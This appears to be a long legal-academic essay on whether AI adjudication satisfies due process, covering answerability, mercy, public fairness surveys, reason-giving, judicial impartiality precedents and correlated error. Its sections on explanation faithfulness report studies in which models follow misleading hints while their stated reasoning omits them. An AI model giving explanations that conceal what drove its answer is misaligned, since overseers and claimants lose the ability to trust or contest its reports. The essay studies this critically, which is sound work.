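Tasioulas agrees that the people who build and deploy an AI judge are responsible for it, but says that their responsibility differs from a human judge's. They answer to everyone for the system in general, while a human judge answers to one litigant for the decision in her case. Huq's point about when humans are involved rests on much the same distinction.

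The other value is reciprocity. Citizens use the law to guide their conduct, and officials use the same law to judge it. At a trial, a defendant can argue that she obeyed the law, and the judge can show in his ruling that he considered her argument. Tasioulas sees this as rational beings recognizing one another, which cannot happen if the judge is a machine that lacks rational autonomy.

Tasioulas first presented these ideas in a 2021 lecture, and he mostly describes AI as systems that find statistical patterns. Language models can now discuss whether a legal system deserves loyalty and say they stand by a ruling. Such a statement may not be a real commitment, but showing that it isn't requires a theory of what commitment involves. An argument based on the consequences a decision-maker faces may be easier to make. A judge who rules corruptly can lose her reputation and her job. An agency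 can switch off a model, but few litigants would feel that this held anyone accountable.

Human procedures often lack answerability too. Officials ended George Eldridge's disability benefits by letter, and he had little chance to make any one of them answer for the decision. Tasioulas expects the objection that he is comparing machines with idealized judges. He replies that people can reasonably hope for these ideals because human adjudication at least makes them possible, but that hope is little help to someone whose payments have stopped.

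But answerability seems to matter most at a later hearing like the one Eldridge could have had. An official who reads the evidence and adopts a decision as her own can answer for it, even if a program drafted it. The argument therefore supports human review more than it supports having a person make the initial decision. It is weakest for people who never ask for review, because no official will answer to them for the decision.

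Tasioulas does not claim that these values always outweigh consistency and cost. He would decide whether to allow AI judges one proposed use at a time, and his argument concerns judges in appeal courts, not benefits officials. It gives courts a reason to hesitate before replacing judges, but he does not offer it as a case for a general right to a human decision-maker.

### Mercy and empathy

In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. One way to understand the last claim is that mercy, in the usual sense, is a free choice to spare someone a punishment that the rules allow, while a program that shortens the sentences of parents with young children is following a rule about parents.

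The line is less clear in practice. Tasioulas points out that the law can itself include mercy, for example when sentencing guidelines treat repentance as a reason for leniency. A machine could apply such a guideline. It could perhaps also respond to sympathetic facts that no guideline mentions, though GPT-4o showed no sign of this in Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment. Whether a more lenient model was really merciful would make little difference to a prisoner released early, though philosophers could debate it.

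Huq makes a simpler objection, that nobody has a right to mercy. Mercy is an official's discretion to soften a consequence that the law permits, and it has become rare even in criminal justice. He sees no reason to start reviving it in cases that algorithms decide.

A defender can accept that nobody is entitled to mercy and still insist on a right to ask for it. A prisoner has no right to a pardon but can petition a governor who has the power to grant one. If software made every decision and no official could change the result, there would be nobody to ask. This is a good answer, but it does not require a human to make the first decision. Huq notes that officials could sometimes show mercy after an algorithm has decided.

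Officials given this power may also use it unfairly, as judges in Virginia did when they departed from a scoring tool's advice. Mercy has a limited role in many benefits cases, where the question is whether someone qualifies, not whether she deserves punishment.

Coglianese is more concerned with empathy. Like Mashaw, he finds the *Mathews* test too narrow, and he expects automated systems to pass it easily. But he opposes a right to a human decision, because not all human decisions are empathetic and the right would preserve human errors and biases. He suggests that courts consider a "right to human empathy" instead. Under such a right, when important interests were at stake, an agency could use software to decide but would also have to provide people who listen and help. Automation could free staff for this work. He quotes a report that found that federal employees spend only 2 percent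 of their time communicating with people outside their agencies.

The value of a sympathetic official depends largely on what the official can do. A woman who explains that she is about to lose her home, and hears that the official is very sorry but can't change the computer's decision, may feel worse than if she had received a letter. The official would be far more useful with the power to correct her file or suspend the decision, but then the right to empathy would become a right to human review.

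### How fair people think AI judges are

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia 2022) tested whether the public sees a difference between human and AI judges. In September 2020, 1,710 American adults each read one of three stories about John Smith, who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, wanted bail after police found marijuana in his car, or was awaiting sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every story. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether people could follow the decision-maker's reasoning. In the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

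In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story. The results were similar:

| Change to the procedure | Effect on fairness rating, 2020 | Effect on fairness rating, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John has a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| People can follow the reasoning | +0.305 | +0.295 |

The preference for a human was clear but modest. Its size did not differ significantly between the camera dispute and the manslaughter sentence, even though years in prison were at stake in the second. A hearing also improved ratings of the algorithm, so participants did not regard talking to a machine as pointless.

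In the 2021 experiment, an algorithm that offered both a hearing and clear reasoning got about the same ratings as a human who offered neither. Chen and colleagues suggest that governments could close the gap between algorithms and humans this way. But the comparison favors the algorithm by giving it a better procedure. An agency that could afford hearings before human officials would still get higher ratings by offering them.

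The researchers also estimated why people preferred the human. Beliefs about accuracy explained 29 percent of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness 27 percent, beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective 12 percent, and beliefs about whether John could voice his arguments only 2 percent. If this is right, much of the public's preference has little to do with dignity and could disappear as people learn that machines make fewer mistakes. But the estimates depend on strong assumptions that the experiment could not test. The participants were also reading about a stranger, and someone who had just lost her own case might care more about having a voice.

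The surveys took place before most people had used a chatbot, but newer research has found the same gap. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants and added a judge who consults an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. Some participants read about a thorough review by the judge and others about a brief one, according to NJB's seminar announcement, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*.

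Adding the judge eliminated the gap, even when the judge barely scrutinized the recommendation. This held for White and conservative participants, but among Black liberals the judge only narrowed the gap. The researchers warn of "human-washing", where nominal human oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. The result is awkward for anyone who cites public opinion in favor of human judges, because the public seems fairly content with a judge who barely reviews the algorithm's recommendation. It also adds to Ben Green's worry that human sign-off helps governments adopt bad software.

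### Why perceived fairness does not establish a right

People who think a procedure is fair are more likely to obey the law, according to research that Chen and colleagues cite. A legislature therefore has a good practical reason to keep human judges if voters prefer them. But a constitutional right is supposed to protect a person even when most people would be happy to do without it. If a survey found that the public thought secret trials were fair, defendants would still be entitled to public ones.

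Perceptions of fairness can also be mistaken. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an agency could manipulate people with long hearings that never affect the result, or with soothing but false explanations. Claimants might rate such an agency as very fair even though it treats them with contempt. It is also possible that an unpopular procedure gives each person the most careful attention.

Public opinion is still more relevant to dignity than to accuracy. A machine's error rate does not depend on what anyone thinks of it, but whether an action is insulting depends partly on what people take it to mean. If nearly everyone took a machine decision as a sign that the government did not think a person worth an official's time, using a machine would be disrespectful, even if the agency meant no harm. The experiments did not measure this, and a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale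 does not suggest that most Americans feel so strongly.

Such meanings can also change. Huq suggests that what seems dehumanizing now may seem sensible and mundane to the next generation. If so, a right based on insult would weaken as people got used to machine decisions. This would not affect the argument from role-reversibility, because a machine still could not take the defendant's place.

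## Can a machine give the reasons that due process requires?

*Goldberg v. Kelly* gave welfare recipients a right to a statement of the reasons for a decision and the evidence behind it. A large language model can write such a statement in seconds. Whether that statement satisfies due process depends on what a claimant needs the reasons for.

### What a claimant may want to know

Ruth Adams, an invented claimant, quits a warehouse job because her employer moves her to the night shift, when nobody can look after her son. In her state, people who quit can get unemployment benefits only if they had good cause. A language model reads her claim and her employer's reply and denies the claim. It writes that a change of shift is an ordinary part of warehouse work and that she never asked to stay on days.

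If Adams asks why she lost, she may want any of the following:

- a process account, which explains how the system arrived at its output and what would have changed it
- a legal justification, which sets out the rule, the facts and how the rule applies to them
- an answer to her objections, from a decision-maker who considers them and either changes the result or explains why not

Each would let her challenge something different.

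| What Adams receives | What she can challenge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Process account | How the system worked | The software could not open the file with her text messages |
| Legal justification | The facts, and the agency's reading of the law | The messages show that she did ask for day shifts, and a state rule treats a major change in hours as good cause |
| Answer to her objections | The agency's response to her side of the story | She says her supervisor threatened to fire anyone who complained, and the agency has to accept or reject that excuse |

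A legal justification or a technical record alone may not be enough for her to contest the decision. If the agency gave her only the legal justification, she might think her messages were read and found unconvincing, when the software had never opened them. The technical record might show the unopened file but not which legal rule she had to argue against. She also had no reason to mention her supervisor's threat until she learned why she had lost.

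### What American law requires

Reasons can help a losing claimant accept the result, though a kind but false explanation may do that just as well as a true one. They also make an appeal possible and restrain whoever decides. The law professor Frederick Schauer, whom Huq cites, describes giving a reason as committing to a general principle. An official who refuses Adams because shift changes are ordinary has to refuse the next worker in her position too, or explain the difference.

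American law most clearly requires a legal justification, though not a very detailed one. Under *Goldberg*, the statement of reasons should show that the decision rested on the law and on evidence from the hearing. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, demands somewhat more. As the law professor Frank Pasquale notes in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (2025), the Supreme Court has held that an agency must give a "satisfactory explanation" that connects the facts it found to the choice it made. But that rule comes from a statute and would not bind Adams's state, although many states have similar laws.

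Courts do not usually make officials explain how they reached a decision, and the 1941 *Morgan* ruling discourages anyone from even asking. Courts have demanded more from software, as in the Idaho and Houston cases, where people received a number and could check it only by learning how the program had calculated it. An agency that uses a language model might argue that it has already solved this problem, because a written justification gives the claimant something else to check. Similarly, according to Zußner (2026), in *Case 2*, Austrian law does not require an authority to disclose source code in order to give adequate reasons.

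Adams also has a right to object, but not necessarily to a detailed reply. Due process gives people a chance "to present their objections", a phrase quoted in Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, and that chance would be worthless if the decision-maker could ignore what they said. But a short statement of reasons can satisfy *Goldberg* without answering every argument a claimant makes.

### Decisions without reasons

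Huq accepts that the demand for reasoned government has deep roots in Anglo-American law, but notes that government often fails to meet it. Police officers stop people in the street, trial judges reject objections to evidence, and the Supreme Court declines to hear appeals, typically without explicit justification. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought even adjudication could keep its integrity without reasons. Huq argues that a state that had to give adequate reasons for everything would be unable to do its basic work.

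These examples do little to defeat Adams's claim. Most are either steps in a longer process or choices the law leaves to an official's discretion, whereas she has lost money the law may entitle her to. Huq therefore also considers a narrower demand, that officials have sound cause for decisions about punishment and welfare.

He replies that machine decisions do have reasons, which people supplied when they designed the system with its purpose in mind. Their choices commit the agency to treating similar people alike and make it harder for an official to act on a grudge. Huq adds that reasons fixed in code may be harder to manipulate afterward than the reasons behind a court's judgment.

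This is a decent defense of the system as a whole, but Adams wants to know about her own case. A designer could explain why the software considers employers' statements, but not why it accepted this employer's statement over hers. Huq himself called the engineers' earlier involvement cold comfort to someone whose case the machine got wrong, and their reasons are cold comfort too.

The agency's written instructions may be the closest thing a language model has to built-in reasons. Suppose the agency instructs the model to treat a shift change as good cause only if the worker first asked for different hours. Adams could argue that the statute contains no such condition, but only if the agency lets her see the instructions.

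### Closed minds and closed machines

Huq also disputes the common claim that machines are more opaque than people. Some opacity is secrecy, and the law protects human secrets too, for instance through contracts that stop employees from taking technical knowledge to a competitor. Designers can reduce the opacity that comes from complexity. They can choose a simpler model, keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed, or build a simpler program that approximates the complicated one. They can also change the inputs and see how the output changes.

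Human minds are not open to inspection either. Scientists have no accepted theory of how brain activity produces thoughts, and Huq quotes two law professors who say that the best judges, like the best athletes, often cannot identify the reasons for their successes. People can still guess one another's beliefs and motives well enough for everyday purposes. Huq adds that a criminal defendant without legal training may find the court system as baffling as any algorithm.

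He is right that nobody can look inside an official's head, but people have a lifetime of practice in guessing what might be there. Adams's lawyer would know to check whether an official disliked people who quit their jobs or was friendly with the employer. A model might instead favor whichever side submitted the longer statement, and it might not occur to anyone to check for that. But once somebody suspects such a bias, they can test for it much more easily in a model than in an official.

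### When a model's explanation is not the real one

An explanation is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", according to a definition by Jacovi and Goldberg that *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses. A fluent explanation can be unfaithful. Earlier experiments described in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) showed that suggesting a wrong answer to a model, or reordering the options in a multiple-choice question, could influence its output without changing its stated reasoning to match. The model had in effect justified an answer it reached in some other way.

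Many current models produce private reasoning before the answer that the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in 12 models that anyone can download. The models answered 498 exam questions accompanied by misleading hints, such as a sign that the user favored a particular wrong answer. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, and in 55.4 percent of these, the visible answer left out something considered in the private reasoning. This rate ranged from 19.6 to 94.7 percent across the models.

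The private reasoning may also be incomplete. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues (not the researchers who surveyed the public about robot judges) found that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20 percent of the time. Their stated reasoning is still more faithful than that of older kinds of models.

If the model's private reasoning includes a factor that the refusal letter omits, the agency could save that reasoning and show it to Adams. If the factor appears in neither, she would have to find it by testing the model.

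The researchers set out to mislead the models and then looked only at the cases in which they had succeeded. They also used exam questions rather than benefits claims, so these numbers do not mean that half of all AI explanations are false. The large differences between models are probably more useful to an agency, because they suggest that it should test the model it plans to use. Researchers are also trying to train models to give more faithful explanations.

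People also rationalize their decisions. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Most did not notice the switch, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Judges may do something similar. In the war crimes experiment that Posner and Saran repeated with GPT-4o, sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, but a judge would be unlikely to cite that sympathy in an opinion.

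It would therefore be unfair to require a perfectly faithful explanation from a machine while accepting whatever an official writes. In one respect the machine is easier to check, since an agency can run Adams's claim again with a single fact changed, whereas an official would remember the first version. But if every claim goes through the same model, a hidden flaw can affect all of them, while different officials have different flaws. Some proceedings also allow an official to be cross-examined, though the 1941 *Morgan* ruling makes that difficult when the official decided the claim.

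An unfaithful explanation does not necessarily make a decision unlawful. If Adams had no good cause to quit and the letter correctly explains why, a court would probably uphold the refusal however the model reached it. An unfaithful explanation is a serious problem when it conceals something improper, such as a preference for large employers. It also weakens the restraint that giving reasons is supposed to provide, because having to justify a decision doesn't constrain a decision-maker that can justify either result equally well.

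### Must a person write the reasons?

The law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) defended a test for AI judges. He would let software decide cases if it could regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing competitions and was safe from hacking, whether or not any human judgment lay behind its opinions. Under this test, the legal justification is what matters. The test has the advantage of judging an opinion by its content, as appeal courts mostly do.

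But readers can find an opinion persuasive without knowing whether it is accurate. Pasquale gives the example of two federal judges whose staff used AI to draft court orders. The orders misquoted state law, mentioned people unconnected to the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants. The judges of a writing competition would have to check every quotation and compare the opinion with the record, or they would reward persuasive opinions even when they were inaccurate.

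Several legal scholars reject Volokh's approach because they think a decision and its reasons are inseparable. A judge who tries to write an opinion may discover that the argument doesn't work and have to change the result. On this view, whoever decides a case must also justify the decision, and a justification added afterward is a pretense.

This is a good account of why reasons matter, but it does not obviously rule out machines. The question is then whether a model's written reasoning affects its conclusion, which researchers can test. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, for example, inserted errors into models' reasoning to see whether what followed changed. If a model's conclusion did depend on its reasoning, the model would be constrained rather as the judge is. Critics can still say that a machine does not understand the law and only produces text that resembles legal reasoning. No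 experiment of this kind would settle that, but it is hard to say what Adams would lose if every step were correct and the result depended on those steps.

The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues more directly that the duty to give reasons limits automation. According to Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), he thinks a court's authority to bind people depends on a justification that is specific to the case, open to review, and written by a human judge who can defend it. He thinks statistical systems cannot provide this because they find correlations and do not give reasons about the case. He would let software support a decision but not replace it, and his test is whether the decision still gets its legal effect from reasoning written by a human.

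De Oliveira's point about correlations works well against a risk score like the one in *Loomis*, which he discusses. It works less well against the letter to Adams, which refers to her job, her shift and what she supposedly failed to ask. The letter may be wrong or unfaithful, but it is specific to her case. His argument against language models therefore depends mainly on requiring a human author. That requirement is too strict if it means that a judge must write every word, since many judges sign opinions their clerks drafted. It is more reasonable to require that a judge has studied the case well enough to defend the opinion under questioning.

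A plan in Nevada shows how hard it may be to meet even that requirement. Pasquale writes that the state intended to use a Google system to read the transcripts and evidence from unemployment appeals and recommend a ruling. A human referee would then sign or revise it. The state expected to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee could not read much of a hearing transcript in five minutes, let alone compare it with the recommended ruling. The state would also investigate whenever a referee disagreed with the system. These investigations may help find errors, but they also give a busy referee a reason to agree with the system.

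The risk is greater because a Nevada court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's. If the system wrote that Adams had never asked for day shifts, and the referee signed without checking, the court might have to accept that as a finding of fact. Adams would have fluent reasons signed by a human, though perhaps no person would have considered her evidence.

Pasquale concludes that in many cases humans should write the reasons, in response to claimants' arguments. He doubts that a program that predicts text can understand what a refusal would do to someone. But he makes an exception for simple cases with low stakes, such as a fishing license or a red-light camera ticket, as long as people can appeal to a human fairly soon and fairly nearby. His position therefore allows a good deal of automation, but it doesn't allow leaving Adams's case to a machine.

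Todd Smith, John Howard and Ralph Edezhath propose a method for finding the parts of adjudication where an agency or court could use high-performing models without offending due process, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026). Dividing the work by task seems more promising than a single rule for every use of AI. In Adams's case, software could safely calculate her past wages, since she could check the arithmetic, but it would be much harder to let software decide whether her supervisor had threatened her.

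### Contesting a decision without a human

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, modeled on due process. They classify versions of this right on two scales, one from precise rules to flexible standards and the other from procedures to substantive rights. For instance, a requirement that an agency respond to a challenge within 30 days would be a procedural rule, while a requirement that it reverse any unreasonable refusal would be a substantive standard.

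Neither of these laws would require a person to handle the challenge. American credit card law already works similarly. If a cardholder disputes a charge in time, the card company must investigate and provide a written explanation by a fixed deadline, but the law doesn't require a person to do either. European law lists the right to contest a decision separately from the right to human intervention, and Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that contesting a decision cannot be reduced to having a human intervene.

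A claimant needs evidence as well as an explanation to contest a decision effectively. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that her credit history is insufficient but cannot check the data or compare herself with other applicants. He proposes letting people change a system's inputs to see whether the result changes, which would not require the owner to reveal how the system works. Adams could resubmit her text messages in a format that the software can read. If the model then approved her claim, she would have strong evidence that the first decision had not taken the messages into account.

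Stewart examined 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025. Of the disputes that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people without any succeeded in 1 of 11. As Stewart acknowledges, the gap almost certainly exaggerates the value of access, because the disputes that reach the courts are not a representative sample. He also classified the cases himself. He counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier for people with strong cases.

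Testing also has drawbacks. Dishonest claimants could use it to find out which story wins, and most people who have just lost their income would not know what to test. Stewart suggests that licensed representatives could do the testing in high-risk areas. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) point out that a challenge to one decision can reveal an error that affects the whole system, so testing may also help other people.

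Adams would still want an answer to her objections. A language model can provide one, but it may change its decision too easily or not easily enough. Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, found that models' answers to legal questions are highly sensitive to counterarguments and to the wording of the prompt. If a model reverses its decision whenever a claimant insists, the result does not really depend on the merits of her argument, and people who argue confidently will do better than people who politely accept the first answer. An agency could check for this by giving the model good and bad objections and seeing whether only the good ones change the result.

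A model that passed this check might still repeat its original mistake. If it misapplied "good cause" when it refused Adams, it will probably do so again when she complains, and give an equally fluent explanation. *Goldberg* required a decision-maker who had taken no part in the determination under review, and an agency would have trouble arguing that a second run of the same model meets that requirement.

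## Is a machine a neutral decision-maker?

*Goldberg v. Kelly* required the decision-maker to be impartial. When someone disputes a decision with a government agency, the agency may have chosen the software that decides the case, written its instructions and recently updated it. The software may therefore favor the agency, even though it seems impartial because it has nothing to gain from the result. American courts have mostly dealt with this problem in human decision-makers, such as judges who profit from convictions or owe their jobs to one of the parties.

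### A mayor, a medical board and a coal executive

In the 1920s the Ohio village of North College Hill, population 1,104, ran what people called "the liquor court". State law let its mayor try Prohibition offenses from anywhere in Hamilton County, which had more than half a million people. Mayor Pugh convicted a man named Tumey of possessing liquor and fined him $100. Pugh received $12 for the conviction and would have received nothing for an acquittal. Over about seven months, these payments added $696.35 to his salary, and the village took $4,471.25 in fines for its general budget.

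The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927). Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that due process forbids a procedure that offers "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to favor the state. Tumey did not have to show that the $12 had influenced Pugh, and the strength of the evidence against Tumey did not matter. Taft's second reason was the village's finances. When a majority of the village's voters petitioned against the liquor court, Pugh had answered that he would keep it going if the village needed the money. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the Court disqualified another mayor even though all the fines went to the town, and added that the chance of a later trial before an impartial judge did not solve the problem.

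The U.S. Supreme Court was more lenient toward agencies that investigate people and then judge them. Wisconsin's medical board suspected Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee, of practicing under a false name, splitting fees and letting an unlicensed doctor work at his clinic. The board investigated him, then planned to decide whether to suspend his license. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Court unanimously allowed this. It presumed that officials who judge cases are honest, and pointed out that a judge who issues an arrest warrant may also preside at the trial. It allowed for exceptions, such as when an agency's first view of the facts rules out fair consideration later. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings*, *Withrow* is largely why lawyers have accepted for decades that federal agencies may combine these functions.

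The third case began when a West Virginia jury awarded Hugh Caperton and his companies $50 million against the A.T. Massey Coal Company. Before the appeal, Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent $3 million supporting Brent Benjamin's campaign for a seat on the state's highest court. That was more than all of Benjamin's other supporters spent combined. Benjamin won, refused to step aside from the case, and joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the award. In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that due process required Benjamin to step aside. Justice Anthony Kennedy compared the situation to one in which "a man chooses the judge in his own cause". He did not decide whether Benjamin was actually biased, and he stressed that the facts were extreme.

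*Tumey* protects people from a judge with a stake in the result, and *Caperton* from a judge who depends on the other side. *Withrow* recognizes the danger that a judge has already made up his mind, but tolerates much of it. These cases give less attention to ordinary prejudice. Taft thought kinship and personal bias were generally matters for legislatures, and Kennedy repeated that personal bias alone does not usually disqualify a judge under the Constitution. Joshua Kastenberg argues that courts should apply *Tumey* more broadly, including to a judge's relationships with the people in the case.

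### No salary and no grudges

A machine would have avoided the problems in North College Hill and West Virginia, at least in their original form. It earns nothing from a conviction, does not run for office, and cannot resent anyone. In *Mayberry v. Pennsylvania* (1971), the Supreme Court gave a defendant who had viciously insulted his judge the right to have a different judge try him for contempt. An agency should still test whether rude letters change a language model's decisions.

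Human judgment also varies for reasons other than money or anger, such as fatigue. *Immigrants vs. Artificial Intelligence* (Guirguis, 2026) criticizes automated asylum decisions but acknowledges that human officers can disagree about the same evidence. A single program should at least avoid the kind of disagreement that Harris County's magistrates showed.

The company that supplies the software may have a stake in the outcome even if the software does not. If an agency pays its supplier a share of every overpayment the system finds, the supplier has much the same incentive as Mayor Pugh, so a fixed fee would be safer. A language model may also answer the same question differently on different occasions, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness.

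### Biases learned from people

A machine with no stake in a case can still treat some groups worse than others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that risk tools leave out race but typically include age. In American criminal data, Black defendants tend to be younger than white defendants, so a tool that assigns higher risk to younger people will tend to give Black defendants higher scores. Leaving out a characteristic can also be unfair, because a tool that omits gender may overestimate the risk that women will reoffend.

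In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 language models for bias. They took 1,100 documents from Chinese criminal cases and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's ethnicity or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They varied 65 characteristics that should not have affected the sentence, producing 177,100 versions of the facts. They counted any change in a model's sentence as inconsistency, and a systematic shift in one direction, such as longer sentences for men, as bias.

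Both problems appeared across the models, and demographic details produced the stronger biases. Newer and larger models were not significantly fairer. Most worryingly, models whose sentences were closer to the real judges' tended to be more biased. One plausible explanation is that they had learned the judges' prejudices along with their sentencing habits. If so, training a model to imitate judges more closely would make it less neutral.

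Hu and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier under Chinese law, so an American agency cannot assume that its own model has the same biases. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found a different pattern when models compared pieces of creative writing and answers to questions. Information about ethnicity made almost no difference, but other superficial cues, such as a text's supposed source or date, changed the models' verdicts. The models often did not mention these cues in their explanations.

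Someone who proved that an agency's model was biased against her ethnic group might still lose under the impartiality cases, because courts have said so little about prejudice in them. She would probably rely on antidiscrimination statutes or on the Equal Protection Clause, which usually requires proof that the government intended to discriminate. Intent is hard to prove when the software learned a pattern that nobody chose.

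But one reason for the Court's approach may be weaker when the decision-maker is a machine. Kennedy explained that courts use objective rules, such as the ban on financial interests, partly because a judge's real motives are hard to discover, even for the judge. Bias is easier to test for in a model than in a person, so a court that accepted such tests as evidence could deal with a model's bias more directly.

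### When the wording changes the verdict

A language model's decision can also depend on how its instructions are phrased, even when the meaning stays the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two models ten questions with competing answers and asked which answer was better. The researchers wrote the request in two styles with the same meaning and ran each 20 times. In 5 of the 20 combinations of model and question, the model's usual choice changed with the style. They conclude that the judge is the combination of the model and its prompt, rather than the model alone.

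That test was small. *JudgeSense* (2026) used 880 items and 25 models and separated the effect of wording from the models' ordinary randomness. Rewording reduced agreement on all four types of task, but the effect was large enough to matter in practice, by the study's own standard, on only two. Neither study used legal cases, so the size of the effect on a benefits claim is unknown.

The Irish experiment in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) gives more direct evidence on whether the quality of legal arguments influences models. It used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland that had divided the judges who heard them. Four models acted as advocates, writing arguments for each side, and 20 versions of various models decided who should win. Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so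 each should have won about half the time if only the merits mattered. Instead, the stronger advocates won between 58 and 71 percent of the time on average, depending on which model was judging. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 percent and over 90 percent of the time.

In benefits disputes, a model that is easily swayed by skillful argument could repeatedly favor a government department that has its own lawyers and software, even if the model has no bias toward government.

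### An agency that instructs its own judge

Suppose the state agency that refused benefits to Ruth Adams, the invented warehouse worker, wants to save money. It writes ten versions of its model's instructions, all faithful to the statute, tests them on old claims, and adopts the one that refuses the most. That version might refuse an extra 3,000 claims in every 100,000, and none of those claimants could find a sentence in the instructions that misstates the law.

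Under *Tumey*, Adams could argue that the agency had the same motive as the village. Her argument would be strong if the agency could spend what it saved, but weaker if the money stayed in a state fund that the agency could not use. Courts cannot treat every interest in saving public money as disqualifying, because then no agency could decide a claim for benefits.

*Withrow* would help the agency, which could argue that it may write the rules, investigate claims and decide them. But the presumption of honesty in *Withrow* is about people. The Court quoted its 1941 ruling in *Morgan*, where it assumed that administrators are "men of conscience and intellectual discipline". The agency might say that this describes the officials who wrote the instructions, but those officials never considered Adams's claim. Even if the presumption does cover them, she should be able to overcome it by proving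 that they picked the wording for its refusal rate. That would be difficult to prove unless the agency had to keep and disclose the nine versions it rejected.

*Caperton* is in some ways the closest precedent, since the agency has chosen the judge in its own case. But agencies have always chosen their own hearing officers, and courts have allowed it. Adams would have to argue that writing a judge's instructions is worse than appointing the judge. She would have a good point, because even after spending $3 million, Blankenship could not tell Benjamin how to weigh the evidence, and Benjamin could have voted against him. Timing would also matter, since Kennedy thought it critical that Blankenship spent the money when Massey's appeal was about to reach the court. An agency that rewrote its instructions while Adams's appeal was pending would therefore look much worse than one that had settled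 them a year earlier.

The agency's best answer is that it may tell its decision-makers what the law means. The Social Security grid in *Heckler v. Campbell* did that, and the Court upheld it. A sensible rule would allow published instructions that interpret the statute, which claimants can read and challenge, and forbid secret ones about whom to believe or how many claims to refuse. But the research on wording suggests that this rule could be hard to enforce, because a harmless-looking change of phrase might have the same effect as an order to refuse more claims. A court would have to examine the instructions' effect on results as well as their wording.

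Crawford and Schultz (2014), in *Big Data and Due Process*, offer a way to limit this kind of control. They describe due process as partly a separation of powers between those who write laws, those who enforce them and those who judge. They compare the designer of a data system to a lawmaker, the person who runs the searches to the executive, and the computer's output to a judge's ruling. Often little or nothing regulates how the three interact. They propose a neutral "data arbiter" who would use records of each decision to check that designers and operators have appropriate and distinct roles.

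Crawford and Schultz, writing about private companies, suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could act as the arbiter. For a government agency, the arbiter would have to be outside the agency. An independent office could choose the model, approve the instructions and prevent changes while cases are pending. *Withrow* suggests that the Constitution does not generally require this much separation, but a legislature could require it. This separation would deal with most of the problem of control without putting a person in charge of each case.

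### The same mistake in every case

Even a model that nobody manipulates creates a risk of correlated error, meaning that the same mistake repeats across many cases because one system decides them all. Suppose 100 officials each handle 100 claims from drivers paid through an app. Each official has a 5 percent chance of misunderstanding the pay records and wrongly refusing all 100 claims. On average, five officials will make this mistake and 500 drivers will lose. Now suppose one model handles all 10,000 claims and also has a 5 percent chance of misunderstanding the records. The average is still 500, but there is a 95 percent chance that nobody loses because of this mistake and a 5 percent chance that all 10,000 drivers do.

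More generally, suppose there are n decision-makers, each with a chance p of making the mistake, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The share who make the mistake has a variance of:

p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the officials' mistakes are independent, ρ is 0, and adding officials makes a disaster less likely. If every decision-maker is a copy of the same model, ρ is 1, and adding copies doesn't change that risk. For real officials, ρ is somewhere in between because they share training, manuals and managers.

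Correlated mistakes also weaken appeals. Suppose an official misreads a driver's records 1 time in 20. If the driver can appeal to a second official with the same error rate, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, the chance that both misread the records is 1 in 400. If the same model decides the appeal and repeats its mistake, the chance is still 1 in 20. A footnote in *Withrow* helps claimants here by reaffirming that when the law requires review of a decision, the reviewer must be someone other than the original decision-maker.

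Guirguis gives the example of CBP One, an app that the U.S. government had asylum seekers at the Mexican border use. Its facial recognition often failed to register people with darker skin, which kept Black asylum seekers from getting appointments. Someone whose face the software cannot read will probably have the same trouble the next day, whereas someone turned away by a prejudiced officer can hope to get a better one.

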